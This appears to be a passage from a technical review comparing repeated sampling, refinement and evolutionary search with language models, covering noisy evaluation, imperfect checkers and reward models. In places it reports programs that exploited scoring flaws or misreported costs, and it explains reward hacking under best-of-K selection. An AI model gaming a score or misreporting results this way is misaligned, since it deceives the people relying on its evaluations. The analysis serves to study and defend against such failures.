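Best-of-K, conditioned sampling and ShinkaEvolve all tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, best-of-K beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while conditioned sampling beat it on four and lost on three.

The two wins for best-of-K also came on problems where all three methods did worse than mathematicians' existing results. In 11 dimensions, best-of-K's 438 spheres beat 402, but a construction with 592 was already known. Gideoni and colleagues note that models often try at first to build such an arrangement directly instead of extending a known one. The results are therefore fair evidence for conditioned sampling as a cheap substitute for ShinkaEvolve, and weaker evidence for best-of-K.

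Running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem, so ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each. Its results can vary a great deal between runs. In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) ran it three times on the same circle problem with the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B. The best run scored 2.616 and the average was 2.476. Rerunning the nine problems could easily change the count by one or two.

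The difference in time is clearer. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem because they can write and run many programs at once. ShinkaEvolve took about ten hours.

Gideoni and colleagues found similar results on two other kinds of task:

- Each method wrote 50 programs for each of ten hard optimization problems. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. The researchers suspect that ShinkaEvolve's strictly sequential search sometimes follows a poor early idea for too long.
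- In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, conditioned sampling did at least as well as a specialized system called AIDE on six, but best-of-K did so on only two. First attempts almost never ran without errors, so the researchers had to add a debugging step to both methods.

They also tested searches for better ways of organizing calls to a model, where noisy evaluation decided most of the results.

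### Hints and formulations

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert advice: the best known score, a suggestion to place larger circles toward the center, and the name of a suitable optimization routine. ShinkaEvolve found its best published packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. A comparison that gives such hints to only one method would therefore be unfair. However, with so few runs, a split at least this favorable to the hints would occur one time in five even if they had no effect.

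The same advice did not help the simple methods. Best-of-K scored 2.626 with it and 2.632 without, and conditioned sampling scored 2.621 with it and 2.6359 without. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that the advice was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes, which other methods may not make. In an earlier version of the paper, they gave best-of-K a helper function that computes the largest possible radii for given centers. With this function and 1,000 samples, best-of-K matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing.

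Changing the problem's formulation made an even bigger difference. For the uncertainty inequality, a candidate is a short list of coefficients that defines a function, and the score is a bound computed from that function. AlphaEvolve and all three methods improved the known bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed four more coefficients and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, every method reached 0.3482, a further improvement of 0.0039, compared with 0.0002 from searching within the old formulation.

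When they limited the circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods reached the same score, 2.514. A tie like this means that the methods have probably reached the limit of what the formulation allows, so more searching would not help. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar for AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, where a good formulation or a mention of the right theorem could determine whether the search got stuck. In the spring experiment, the equivalent would be to let the controller change the force more often, because sampling more plans at the old step length cannot have the same effect.

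### Where evolution keeps its lead

Other experiments favor evolution over repeated prompting. Assumpção and colleagues compared their system, CodeEvolve, with a version that sent the model the same prompt and starting program every time. CodeEvolve had better average results on all their benchmark problems. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method used Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate 64 programs. The evolutionary versions sampled 16 programs and then made four changes in each of 12 rounds, and they improved throughout. Prompting alone gained little after the first samples.

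Both experiments gave the methods equal numbers of programs, which favors evolution because its longer prompts use more tokens per program. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens in the logs of 600 runs with GPT-5-mini, covering three evolutionary systems and five tasks. An evolved program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, including retries, and an independent sample took between 4,000 and 6,000. The average ratio was 5.7.

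Oved and colleagues then compared the best scores at equal tokens, which gave sampling about six times as many attempts. Evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was 23% to 28%. They conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artifact of measuring the budget in programs rather than tokens.

Their table supports a milder conclusion. Even when both methods produced the same number of programs, evolution led by no more than 6% in the same 12 combinations, after the researchers had removed programs that exploited flaws in the scoring. Over all 15 combinations, comparing at equal tokens instead reduced evolution's average lead only from 9% to 7%. Six times as many samples made so little difference because sampling had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of the sample added nothing on circle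 packing, 1.4% on Heilbronn and 3.6% on Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud providers. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended.

A difference of a few percent can also matter a lot. In circle packing, a score 4% below 2.636 is about 2.53, whereas the last several records differ only in the third decimal place or beyond. In a scheduling task, a 4% improvement might not justify the engineering work. Whether a given percentage matters therefore depends on how much the improvement is worth in that task.

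In *Evolution or Illusion?*, the same team (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) also asked whether one long evolutionary run is better than several short ones. They gave each system 40 runs of 200 steps on each task, then used the logs to calculate the expected best score for every combination of fewer or shorter runs. With a budget of 800 programs on a server-scheduling task, the best split was four runs of 196 steps for EvoX and 36 runs of 22 steps for OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve. The choice made little difference for EvoX, whose expected score was 26.254 with one full run and 26.256 with 40.

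Repeated runs do help on other tasks. On Heilbronn, OpenEvolve's expected best score rose from 0.0293 with one run to 0.0339 with 40, a gain of 16%. The ranking of the systems also changed with the number of runs. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last of the three with one run and first with 40, but the token study later found that EvoX's top program had misreported its costs, so this reversal may not be genuine. On Heilbronn, AdaEvolve led with one run and EvoX with 40, although by less than 1%. Comparisons based on one run per method, including Gideoni and colleagues' comparison with ShinkaEvolve, are therefore weak evidence of which system would score best with more runs.

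### Sampling until the scores level off

If sampling levels off while refinement continues to improve, it makes sense to switch from one to the other. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, tested this on five tasks:

- Cloudcast,
- scheduling a job with a deadline on cheap cloud machines that may become unavailable,
- packing 26 circles,
- finding a short route through 100 cities,
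- writing a prompt that helps a small model with school mathematics.

The 12 refinement procedures combined four ways of asking the model for a new candidate with three ways of choosing parents. Each procedure kept its 15 best candidates. In the sampling arm, the model saw only the starting candidate each time. Both arms had the same token budget on each task, ranging from 150,000 tokens for the prompts to 2 million for Cloudcast.

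Most refinement procedures did better than sampling on the route task but worse on circle packing. Several procedures beat sampling on every task, but they were different ones each time. Someone with a new task would not know which to pick, and trying all 12 would use 12 times the budget.

#### Why more variety did not help

Refinement produced less varied candidates than sampling, and the variety shrank as the search went on. The obvious fix is to force new candidates to be different. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried five rules that kept a new candidate out of the population if it resembled one already there. Three of the tasks had these average results:

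| Rule for rejecting a new candidate | Job cost (lower is better) | Route length (lower is better) | Circle packing (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.94 | 1,719 | 2.44 |
| Exact copy | 93.93 | 1,721 | 2.04 |
| Similarity above 0.95 | 95.79 | 1,777 | 2.19 |
| Similarity above 0.8 | 91.68 | 1,775 | 2.34 |
| Above 0.95, and a model judges it not new | 95.93 | 1,744 | 2.33 |
| Above 0.8, and a model judges it not new | 94.82 | 1,735 | 2.26 |

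Only one of these 15 results is better than the result with no rule, and that lead is well within the margin of error. On the other two tasks, the rules made almost no difference. Three established systems, ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and optimize_anything, produced more varied candidates on some tasks but did not reliably score higher.

Losing diversity is harmful when the search settles on a poor idea. If it has settled on a good one, similar candidates may be small improvements, which a rule against similarity would discard. The runs that ended best on Cloudcast also lost diversity over time.

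Early scores were a better guide. Across 75 runs per task, those whose first 15 candidates had a higher median score tended to end with a higher best score. The good start may not have caused the good finish, since a procedure that suits the task would do well both early and late. To test whether it did, Sakarvadia and colleagues gave the same procedures better starting candidates.

#### The switching rule

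Their method works with any refinement procedure:

1. Choose a total budget, the smallest improvement that counts (δ), and a waiting period (N), which is a percentage of the budget.
2. Sample candidates in parallel batches and record the best score so far.
3. Stop sampling when the best score has risen by less than δ over the last N percent of the budget.
4. Go through the samples from best to worst. Keep each one unless its similarity to a candidate already kept is above 0.98, and stop at 15. If there are too few, fill the remaining places with the best of the others that are not exact copies.
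5. Spend the rest of the budget on refinement, starting from these 15.

In circle packing, the budget was 200,000 tokens, δ was 0.1 and N was 10%, or 20,000 tokens. Suppose a sample costs 2,000 tokens and a refined candidate costs 4,000. The waiting period is then ten samples. The search might go like this:

| Samples | Tokens spent | Best score so far | Gain over the last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
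| 10 | 20,000 | 2.10 | – |
| 20 | 40,000 | 2.31 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 60,000 | 2.36 | 0.05 |

Sampling stops after 30 candidates, and the remaining 140,000 tokens are enough for 35 refined candidates. Refinement alone would have produced 50, so the 30 samples replaced 15 refinements. The switch is worthwhile if 30 samples provide a better starting point than 15 refinements would have. It also saves time because, with ten samples per batch and one refinement at a time, the search takes 38 rounds of calls instead of 50.

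Sakarvadia and colleagues tested five fixed splits of the budget, mostly from 10% to 90% sampling, and averaged the results over the 12 procedures. On every task, sampling first and then refining did better than either method alone, as long as enough of the budget was left for refinement. The switching rule usually chose a split close to the best of the five. Light filtering for near-copies was enough, and when they required the 15 starting candidates to differ more, the candidates were worse on average and so were the final results.

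The rule also set the sampling budget for the established systems, but they received only the single best sample. Their final scores were 2% to 21% higher than when they spent the whole budget themselves. These percentages come from tasks with different scoring scales, so they don't show where the method helps most. On circle packing, for example, the established systems averaged 2.51 without the sampling stage, and matching the best known packing would raise that by only 5%.

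The weak point is the choice of δ and N. The researchers set N from the sampling curves for the same tasks, and they describe the rule as a proof of concept. Across the five tasks, N was 10% or 25% of the budget, and δ ranged from 0.0002 on Cloudcast to 30 on the route, because it depends on the scale of the score. The same settings usually worked when they changed the language model, but the settings for a new task would have to be guessed. If N is set to 25%, at least a quarter of the budget goes to sampling, even if no later sample is better than the tenth.

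This rule is cruder than the adaptive methods in the previous section because it makes one decision instead of one per candidate. It can't return to sampling if refinement gets stuck. But the sampling stage runs in parallel, and the rule needs no model of how scores behave.

### Rewriting the code around an agent

Some researchers search for a better agent instead of a better answer. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, and its harness is everything around the model, including the instructions, tools, memory and control code. In harness evolution, the agent attempts a set of tasks, a second agent reads the records of those attempts and rewrites the harness, and the cycle repeats. As with GenePlan's programs, the hope is that the result of one search will help with many later tasks.

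*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with best-of-K and refinement on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each method had five attempts per task. The paper also tested a version that rewrites the harness separately for each task. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. When tests were available, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

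| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Best-of-K | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One evolving harness for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness rewritten for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Evolving a shared harness did worse than both simple methods in both columns. The comparison somewhat favors it, because the budget counts attempts at the tasks but leaves out the work of the agent that rewrites the harness.

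With test results as feedback, refinement solved more tasks than best-of-K for all three models. Without tests, best-of-K did better, even though the model had to choose among five independent solutions by its own judgment, because�refinement had to revise without knowing what was wrong. This agrees with the mathematics and coding experiments, in which "Please re-answer" was poor feedback and detailed errors helped revisions catch up. Terminal-Bench tasks also require much exploration, and the refining agent had a summary of its last attempt, so it could avoid repeating some of that work.

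A shared harness could still be worthwhile if it helped with new tasks. To check this, Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used ten more to choose the best version, and tested that version on the remaining 34. The original and evolved harnesses both had an average success rate of 63.2%. With so few test tasks, a gain of a few points could have gone undetected, but a large one would probably have shown up.

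The result was different in games, where agents scored higher when they could keep notes and write their own tools. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar visual games without instructions, and the score compares the number of actions an agent needs with a human's. Each agent had 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 over 25 games with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could keep notes in a memory, and 77.5 when it could also write its own tools and skills during the game. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 with the fixed harness to 38.2 with memory, tools and skills. Some of the tools compared successive screens or kept track of routes, which would save an agent from working out the same thing again. The gains were smaller on five longer strategy and simulation games, with 12 hours for each. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 48.3 to 54.7, and GPT-5.4 from 45.9 to 49.8.

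Wang and colleagues think harness changes helped here because the games were hard and unfamiliar and gave detailed feedback, whereas a basic command line is enough for most solvable Terminal-Bench tasks. The gains came from adapting to one game at a time, so they don't show that a harness evolved for one game would work on another. The limits of 2,000 actions and 12 hours don't cover tokens, and the paper doesn't compare how many each version used.

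## Selection when the score is noisy, predicted or incomplete

Most of the methods so far rely on a program that scores candidates correctly or nearly so. Many planning tasks have no such program, so the score comes from a small test, a trained model or a prediction. The highest-scoring candidate may then not be the best, and drawing more candidates can make the choice worse.

### The luckiest of K candidates

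Suppose ten question-answering programs are all 60% accurate, and a researcher tests each once on 30 questions. The measured accuracies vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30), or 8.9 percentage points.

These accuracies roughly follow a bell curve. The highest of K draws from a standard bell curve lies below x only if all K draws do. This has probability Φ(x)^K, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw lies below x. The average highest draw is therefore

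e_K = ∫ x · K · Φ(x)^(K−1) · φ(x) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the curve at x. For K = 10 this is 1.54, so the winner's expected score is

0.60 + 1.54 × 0.089 = 0.74

The winner looks 74% accurate but is no better than the other nine. With 100 programs, e_K is 2.51 and the winner looks 82% accurate.

If the candidates differ in true accuracy, selection helps, but the real gain is smaller than the measured one. When true accuracies have standard deviation s and the test adds noise with standard deviation σ, only a share s²/(s² + σ²) of the winner's measured lead over the average is real. If s is 4 points, the winner of the 30-question test scores about 75%, but its true accuracy is 62.5% on average. With 300 questions per program, the winner scores about 67.5% and its true accuracy is 65% on average. A perfect test would find a program that is 66% accurate, so the longer test achieves most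 of the possible gain.

Gideoni and colleagues had this problem when they searched for agent designs, which were programs that could call GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, up to ten times per AIME question. They compared ShinkaEvolve, the earlier system ADAS, and best-of-K with 50 designs. They ran each design three times on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, then tested the best design from each method on AIME 2025.

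All three winners scored more than 10 points lower on the new questions. A majority vote over five or ten answers, which needs no search, lost only about 5 points and beat all three. The winners' scores on the 2024 questions also fell when the researchers tested them ten times instead of three. ShinkaEvolve's design had a 49% chance of beating best-of-K's, so the more elaborate search gave no advantage.

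Luck and harder questions can explain nearly all of the drop. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that about 60 repetitions of the questions are needed to bring the standard deviation down to half a point. With three repetitions, it would therefore be 2.2 points, and the best of 50 equally good designs would look 5 points better than it is. Judging by the majority vote, the 2025 questions were also harder, which accounts for about another 5 points.

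Their remedy is to test in stages, giving every design a short test and the best 20% a longer one. Testing 50 designs three times each and the top ten another ten times each takes 250 repetitions, compared with 500 for testing all 50 ten times. The saving matters because one evaluation typically costs $1 to $10.

They also replaced the average score with the probability of dominance, which is the chance that one run of a design beats one run of each of its rivals. In their example, one design always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but the first wins nine comparisons out of ten. This measure guards against choosing a design whose average is high only because of a rare lucky run. However, someone who will use a design thousands of times and wants the most correct answers should still prefer the higher average.

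With both changes, best-of-K found a design that beat the earlier winners on AIME 2025. Better testing therefore made the search reliable, but the design did only about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which takes a few lines of code.

### Checkers that accept wrong plans

Suppose 5% of a planner's plans are right, and a checker accepts every right plan and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 plans, it accepts the 50 right ones and about 48 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 51% of the accepted plans are right. More draws make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but they do not change the 51%. In general, if a share p of the plans is right and the checker accepts a share f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted plans that are right is

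p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

The table shows this for f = 5%.

| Plans that are right | Accepted plans that are right | Average draws until the checker accepts one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 83% | 4.2 |
| 5% | 51% | 10 |
| 1% | 17% | 17 |

A weak planner therefore gains the least from an imperfect checker, even though it needs selection the most. Drawing more plans does not help here, but a stricter checker does. If f falls from 5% to 1%, the 51% rises to 84%.

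An incomplete checker can have a much higher f, because it accepts every plan whose only faults are ones it does not test for. For example, if a program checked only whether GPT-5.6's plans for the TREK travel benchmark were physically possible, about 54% of the plans it accepted would be right.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each task's original tests as the checker, then ran a much larger set of tests to determine which accepted programs were correct. For example, one task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also truncated each number to an integer passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the larger set, which included decimals.

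Weaker models produced more of these false acceptances. For some of these models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so they could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of draws. The problem came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

#### When to stop drawing

If a wrong program does harm, it can be better to give up than to keep drawing until the checker accepts something. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, a wrong one a negative value, and no program a value of 0. When a wrong program had a value of -4, the best limit on draws was five or fewer for all four models tested. The best limit was often below ten with other penalties too, but it was much higher for the Code Llama models when the penalty was small.

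The reason for stopping is that each rejection makes it more likely that the task is a hard one. Their theoretical model has two kinds of task. With values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% success rate per draw, and the rest are hard, with a 13% success rate. The checker accepts every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones. These values give the following shares of all tasks:

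| Draw | Tasks still open before it | Ends with a correct program | Ends with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

Another draw is worthwhile as long as the third column divided by the fourth is greater than the harm of a wrong program divided by the value of a correct one. If the harm equals the value, the model should stop after the second draw. If the harm is twice the value, it should stop after the first, and if the harm is ten times the value, it should not attempt the task. The third column divided by the fourth never falls below 0.6, so if the harm is less than 0.6 times the value, there is no reason to stop.

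The experiments used human-written tests and models from 2024 or earlier. Stronger models solve more tasks, so fewer of their accepted programs are wrong, but the limit follows from arithmetic and applies to any imperfect checker.

### Learned scores and too many candidates

When nobody can write a checker, developers often train a reward model on examples rated by people or programs to predict how good an answer is. Its errors are a particular problem for best-of-K, because selection favors candidates whose scores are too high.

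Suppose one plan in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score because of a fault in the reward model. Best-of-10 returns such a plan 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. Ordinary programs used for scoring can have such faults too. In the evolutionary searches described in the previous section, one system's top program had misreported its costs.

Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking. As Stroebl and colleagues note, Gao and colleagues showed in 2022 that optimizing against a reward model can lower true performance. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how the damage depends on the number of candidates. If true scores lie between 0 and 1, the gap between the best achievable score and the true score of the chosen answer is at most about

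C · log(1/ε) / K + √K · ε

up to constant factors and once K is large enough. Here ε is the reward model's typical error (the root mean square over the language model's answers), and C measures how rare good answers are. If there is one good answer and the model writes it with probability p, C is 1/p.

The first term falls as K grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a large error. The squared error of the chosen answer cannot exceed the sum of the squared errors of all K answers. That sum averages K · ε², and the square root of this average is √K · ε.

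If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and we ignore the constants and the logarithm, the sum is smallest near K = 160, where it is 0.19. At K = 10,000 it reaches 1, so the bound guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, and a reward model whose errors are small and harmless could do much better. But Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss itself, and not just the bound, grows with √K · ε.

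Choosing K well limits the damage, but the best K depends on the reward model's error and can differ for every prompt. Huang and colleagues propose a different way of selecting, which they call inference-time pessimism:

1. Draw K answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the K answers is 1. The user sets β, which controls how cautious the method is.
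3. Draw new answers one at a time. Reject any that score below λ, and accept the others with probability (score − λ)/(1 − λ).
4. Return the first accepted answer. If none of the K new answers is accepted, return one more draw.

For example, suppose the first four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.1. The threshold is then 0.5, because the four scores give 0, 0, (0.6 − 0.5)/0.1 = 1 and (0.8 − 0.5)/0.1 = 3, which average 1. A new answer scoring 0.8 has a 60% chance of acceptance, and one scoring 0.6 has a 20% chance.

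This rule limits how much selection can favor any one answer. In the example, no answer becomes more than (1 − 0.5)/0.1 = 5 times as likely as in a single draw, so the plan that exploits the reward model has at most about a 0.5% chance of being the result, however large K is. Best-of-K, by contrast, can make a rare answer up to K times as likely.

Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β, the method does about as well as any method can with the same reward model. But it needs a second batch of draws, and the right β depends on the reward model's error, which is usually unknown. If β is too large, the method loses most of the benefit of selection. They compared it with best-of-K on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using an existing reward model. As K grew, the accuracy of best-of-K rose and then fell, while their method's accuracy did not decline.

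### Likelihood and critiques in place of a checker

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models*, combined sampling and refinement without a checker or a reward model. The task was to write the PDDL rules of a planning puzzle from either an English description or a file that defines one problem. A mistake in these rules can make every plan based on them wrong.

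The model writes eight versions of the rules, and the method keeps those to which the model gave the highest probability. Each round of refinement then takes two model calls, one to criticize the rules and one to rewrite them. The table gives the percentage of rule files that passed a PDDL validation program, which was not used in the selection. The first three rows are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model.

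| Method | From a description | From a problem file |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 21.9 | 18.4 |
| Best-of-8 | 73.1 | 63.3 |
| Best-of-8, then five rounds of refinement | 85.2 | 71.4 |
| o1-mini, one sample | 41.7 | 33.7 |
| o1-preview, one sample | 55.8 | 52.4 |

The paper's introduction labels o1-mini's results "o1", which makes the lead over OpenAI's reasoning models look larger than it was. The small model still beat o1-preview on both tasks, though it used 18 calls and o1-preview used one.

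Most of the gain came from sampling, and the gain is surprisingly large for such a simple way of choosing. If every description had the same 21.9% chance per sample, a perfect checker would find a valid file among eight samples 86% of the time, and less often if some descriptions were harder than others. Choosing by probability would have to be almost as good as a perfect checker to reach 73.1%. The method can keep several of the eight files, so the result may be this high because a description counted as solved if any of the kept files passed.

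The score also favors short files, because it adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities and every extra token lowers the sum. A file of 400 tokens with a typical token probability of 0.90 scores −42, so it ranks below a file of 300 tokens with a typical probability of only 0.88, which scores −38.

Yu and colleagues also tested larger amounts of sampling and refinement. With sampling alone, results improved up to about 32 samples and then levelled off at about 260 of the 283 descriptions (92%). This was better than eight samples with five rounds of refinement. Continuing the refinement for 80 rounds raised the total to more than 270, but that takes 168 calls.

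Refinement from a single sample did much worse. Another small model, DeepSeek-Coder, wrote valid rules for fewer than 200 descriptions when it refined one sample, and for about 270 when it started from the best of eight. This agrees with the experiments on searching for algorithms, where sampling first, then refining, was the best use of a fixed budget. Neither sampling nor refining helped much when the model lacked the necessary knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B solved no descriptions with refinement from one sample and only about ten with the combined method.

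The critiques could correct rules that contradict the description. In Blocksworld, the best of eight samples still marked the lower block as clear after the hand had stacked another block on it, and a critique pointed this out. In a puzzle about changing tires, the sampled rules required a container to be closed before the agent could take something out of it. A model can find both mistakes by comparing the rules with the description. However, files with these mistakes could still be grammatically valid PDDL, so if the validation program tested only their form, the success rates would overstate how often the rules were correct.

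### Training a selector on results

A small model can also learn from the results of earlier choices which plan to pick. *Code Driven Planning with Domain-Adaptive Critic* (Tian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, CoPiC, and tests it on household tasks and two computer games. A language model first writes three planning programs for each type of task. At every step, each program proposes a plan for the current situation, and the small model picks one of the three.

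The selector is TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Like Yu and colleagues' method, it scores a plan by the probability of its text, but it divides the log probability by the number of words so that long plans are not penalized. It picks a plan at random, giving higher-scoring plans a greater chance. Reinforcement learning adjusts the selector using the resulting rewards, while the larger model rewrites the programs based on their failures. If the selector scores a bad plan too highly, the plan fails and training lowers its score, a correction that a fixed reward model cannot make.

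These rewards can come much later than the choice. In the game NetHack, CoPiC learned to keep the player's pet alive, because the pet helps defeat monsters. A score for immediate progress would probably not have captured this benefit.

On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, CoPiC used GPT-3.5 and learned from 20 practice tasks of each type. It then solved every new task in five of the six types and 94% of those in the sixth, without further calls to GPT-3.5. Across all three environments, Tian and colleagues report a success rate 20.29 points higher than the other language-model methods and a 79.39% reduction in tokens. The conference version, *Code Driven Planning with Domain-Adaptive Selector* (2026), reports a 19.14% improvement in success rate and the same reduction in tokens.

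The 20.29-point lead is over the average of four rival methods. On ALFWorld, CoPiC averaged 99% across the six task types with 1.0 million tokens, while the best rival, REPL-Plan, averaged 89% with 3.3 million. More than half of CoPiC's tokens went through TinyLlama, which is far cheaper to run than GPT-3.5. CoPiC's token count leaves out the computation for training the selector, and that training makes sense only if there are many similar tasks.

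On two types of household task, success was 20% to 60% higher with the selector than with a random choice among the three plans. In a test on building units in the game StarCraft II, a third to two thirds of the runs succeeded with one program, and all of them succeeded with two, three or four. These percentages are consistent with just three runs per setting, so they show that a second program helped but not whether three are better than two.

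### Scoring actions by their predicted results

In LLMPC, an exact simulation shows where each plan leads. Lu and colleagues, whose agent for household and science tasks came up earlier, replaced the simulation with a language model's prediction. At each step, the agent proposes up to eight actions, and a world model predicts what the agent would observe after each one. Another call gives each prediction a cost C from 0 to 100, based on progress and risk. The program then gives each action a weight proportional to

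exp(−C/λ)

with λ = 10, so an action with a cost of 10 gets 20 times the weight of one with a cost of 40. A final call sees the predictions and weights and chooses an action. It picked an action with the highest weight about 80% of the time.

Errors in the predicted costs limit how well this works. If every predicted cost is within e of the true cost, the action with the lowest predicted cost is at most 2e worse than the best of the eight. This is because its true cost is at most e above its predicted cost, its predicted cost is no higher than the best action's, and the best action's predicted cost is at most e above that action's true cost. But e is the largest error among the candidates, so it tends to grow as the agent considers more candidates.

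With the open model Gemma-4-26B, the agent completed 65.7% of the household tasks in a single trial. ReAct, a standard agent that proposes one action at a time without predicting its result, completed 20.1%, and the best rival method completed 32.8%. On the science tasks, the agent completed 46.7%, ReAct 31.1% and the best rival method 36.7%.

Choosing among actions accounts for little of this gain. With only one proposed action per step, the agent still completed 60.4% of the household tasks and 43.3% of the science tasks. These rates are 5.3 and 3.4 points lower than with several proposed actions, a difference of seven tasks out of 134 and three out of 90.

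They could also be an example of the luckiest candidate winning. Lu and colleagues tried five limits on the number of actions, from 1 to 16, and used the one with the highest single-trial scores. If the limit made no difference and the runs were independent, we would still expect the best of five to score almost 5 points above the average on the household tasks. The actual lead was 3.3 points.

The agent's memory of earlier steps, which it uses for both proposals and predictions, seems to matter more. Without it, success fell to 56.7% on the household tasks and 38.9% on the science tasks. The weighting rule made little difference on the science tasks. On the household tasks, λ = 1, which nearly always gives most of the weight to the lowest cost, did as well as λ = 10. The much flatter weights at λ = 50 lowered success to 53.7%. Softer weights can prevent over-optimization, but there may be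 little of it with so few candidates.

Prediction slows the new agent down. With Gemma, each of its steps took 6.72 seconds, compared with 0.51 seconds for ReAct, so five ReAct trials would take less time than one trial of the new agent if all the trials had the same number of steps. On the household tasks, five ReAct trials with Gemma still solved only 24.6%. On the science tasks with another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, at least one of five ReAct trials succeeded for 52.2% of the tasks, while the new agent solved 32.2% in a single trial. Five ReAct trials can therefore be a better use of the time than one trial of the new agent, provided that the agent can reset the environment and has a reliable signal of success.
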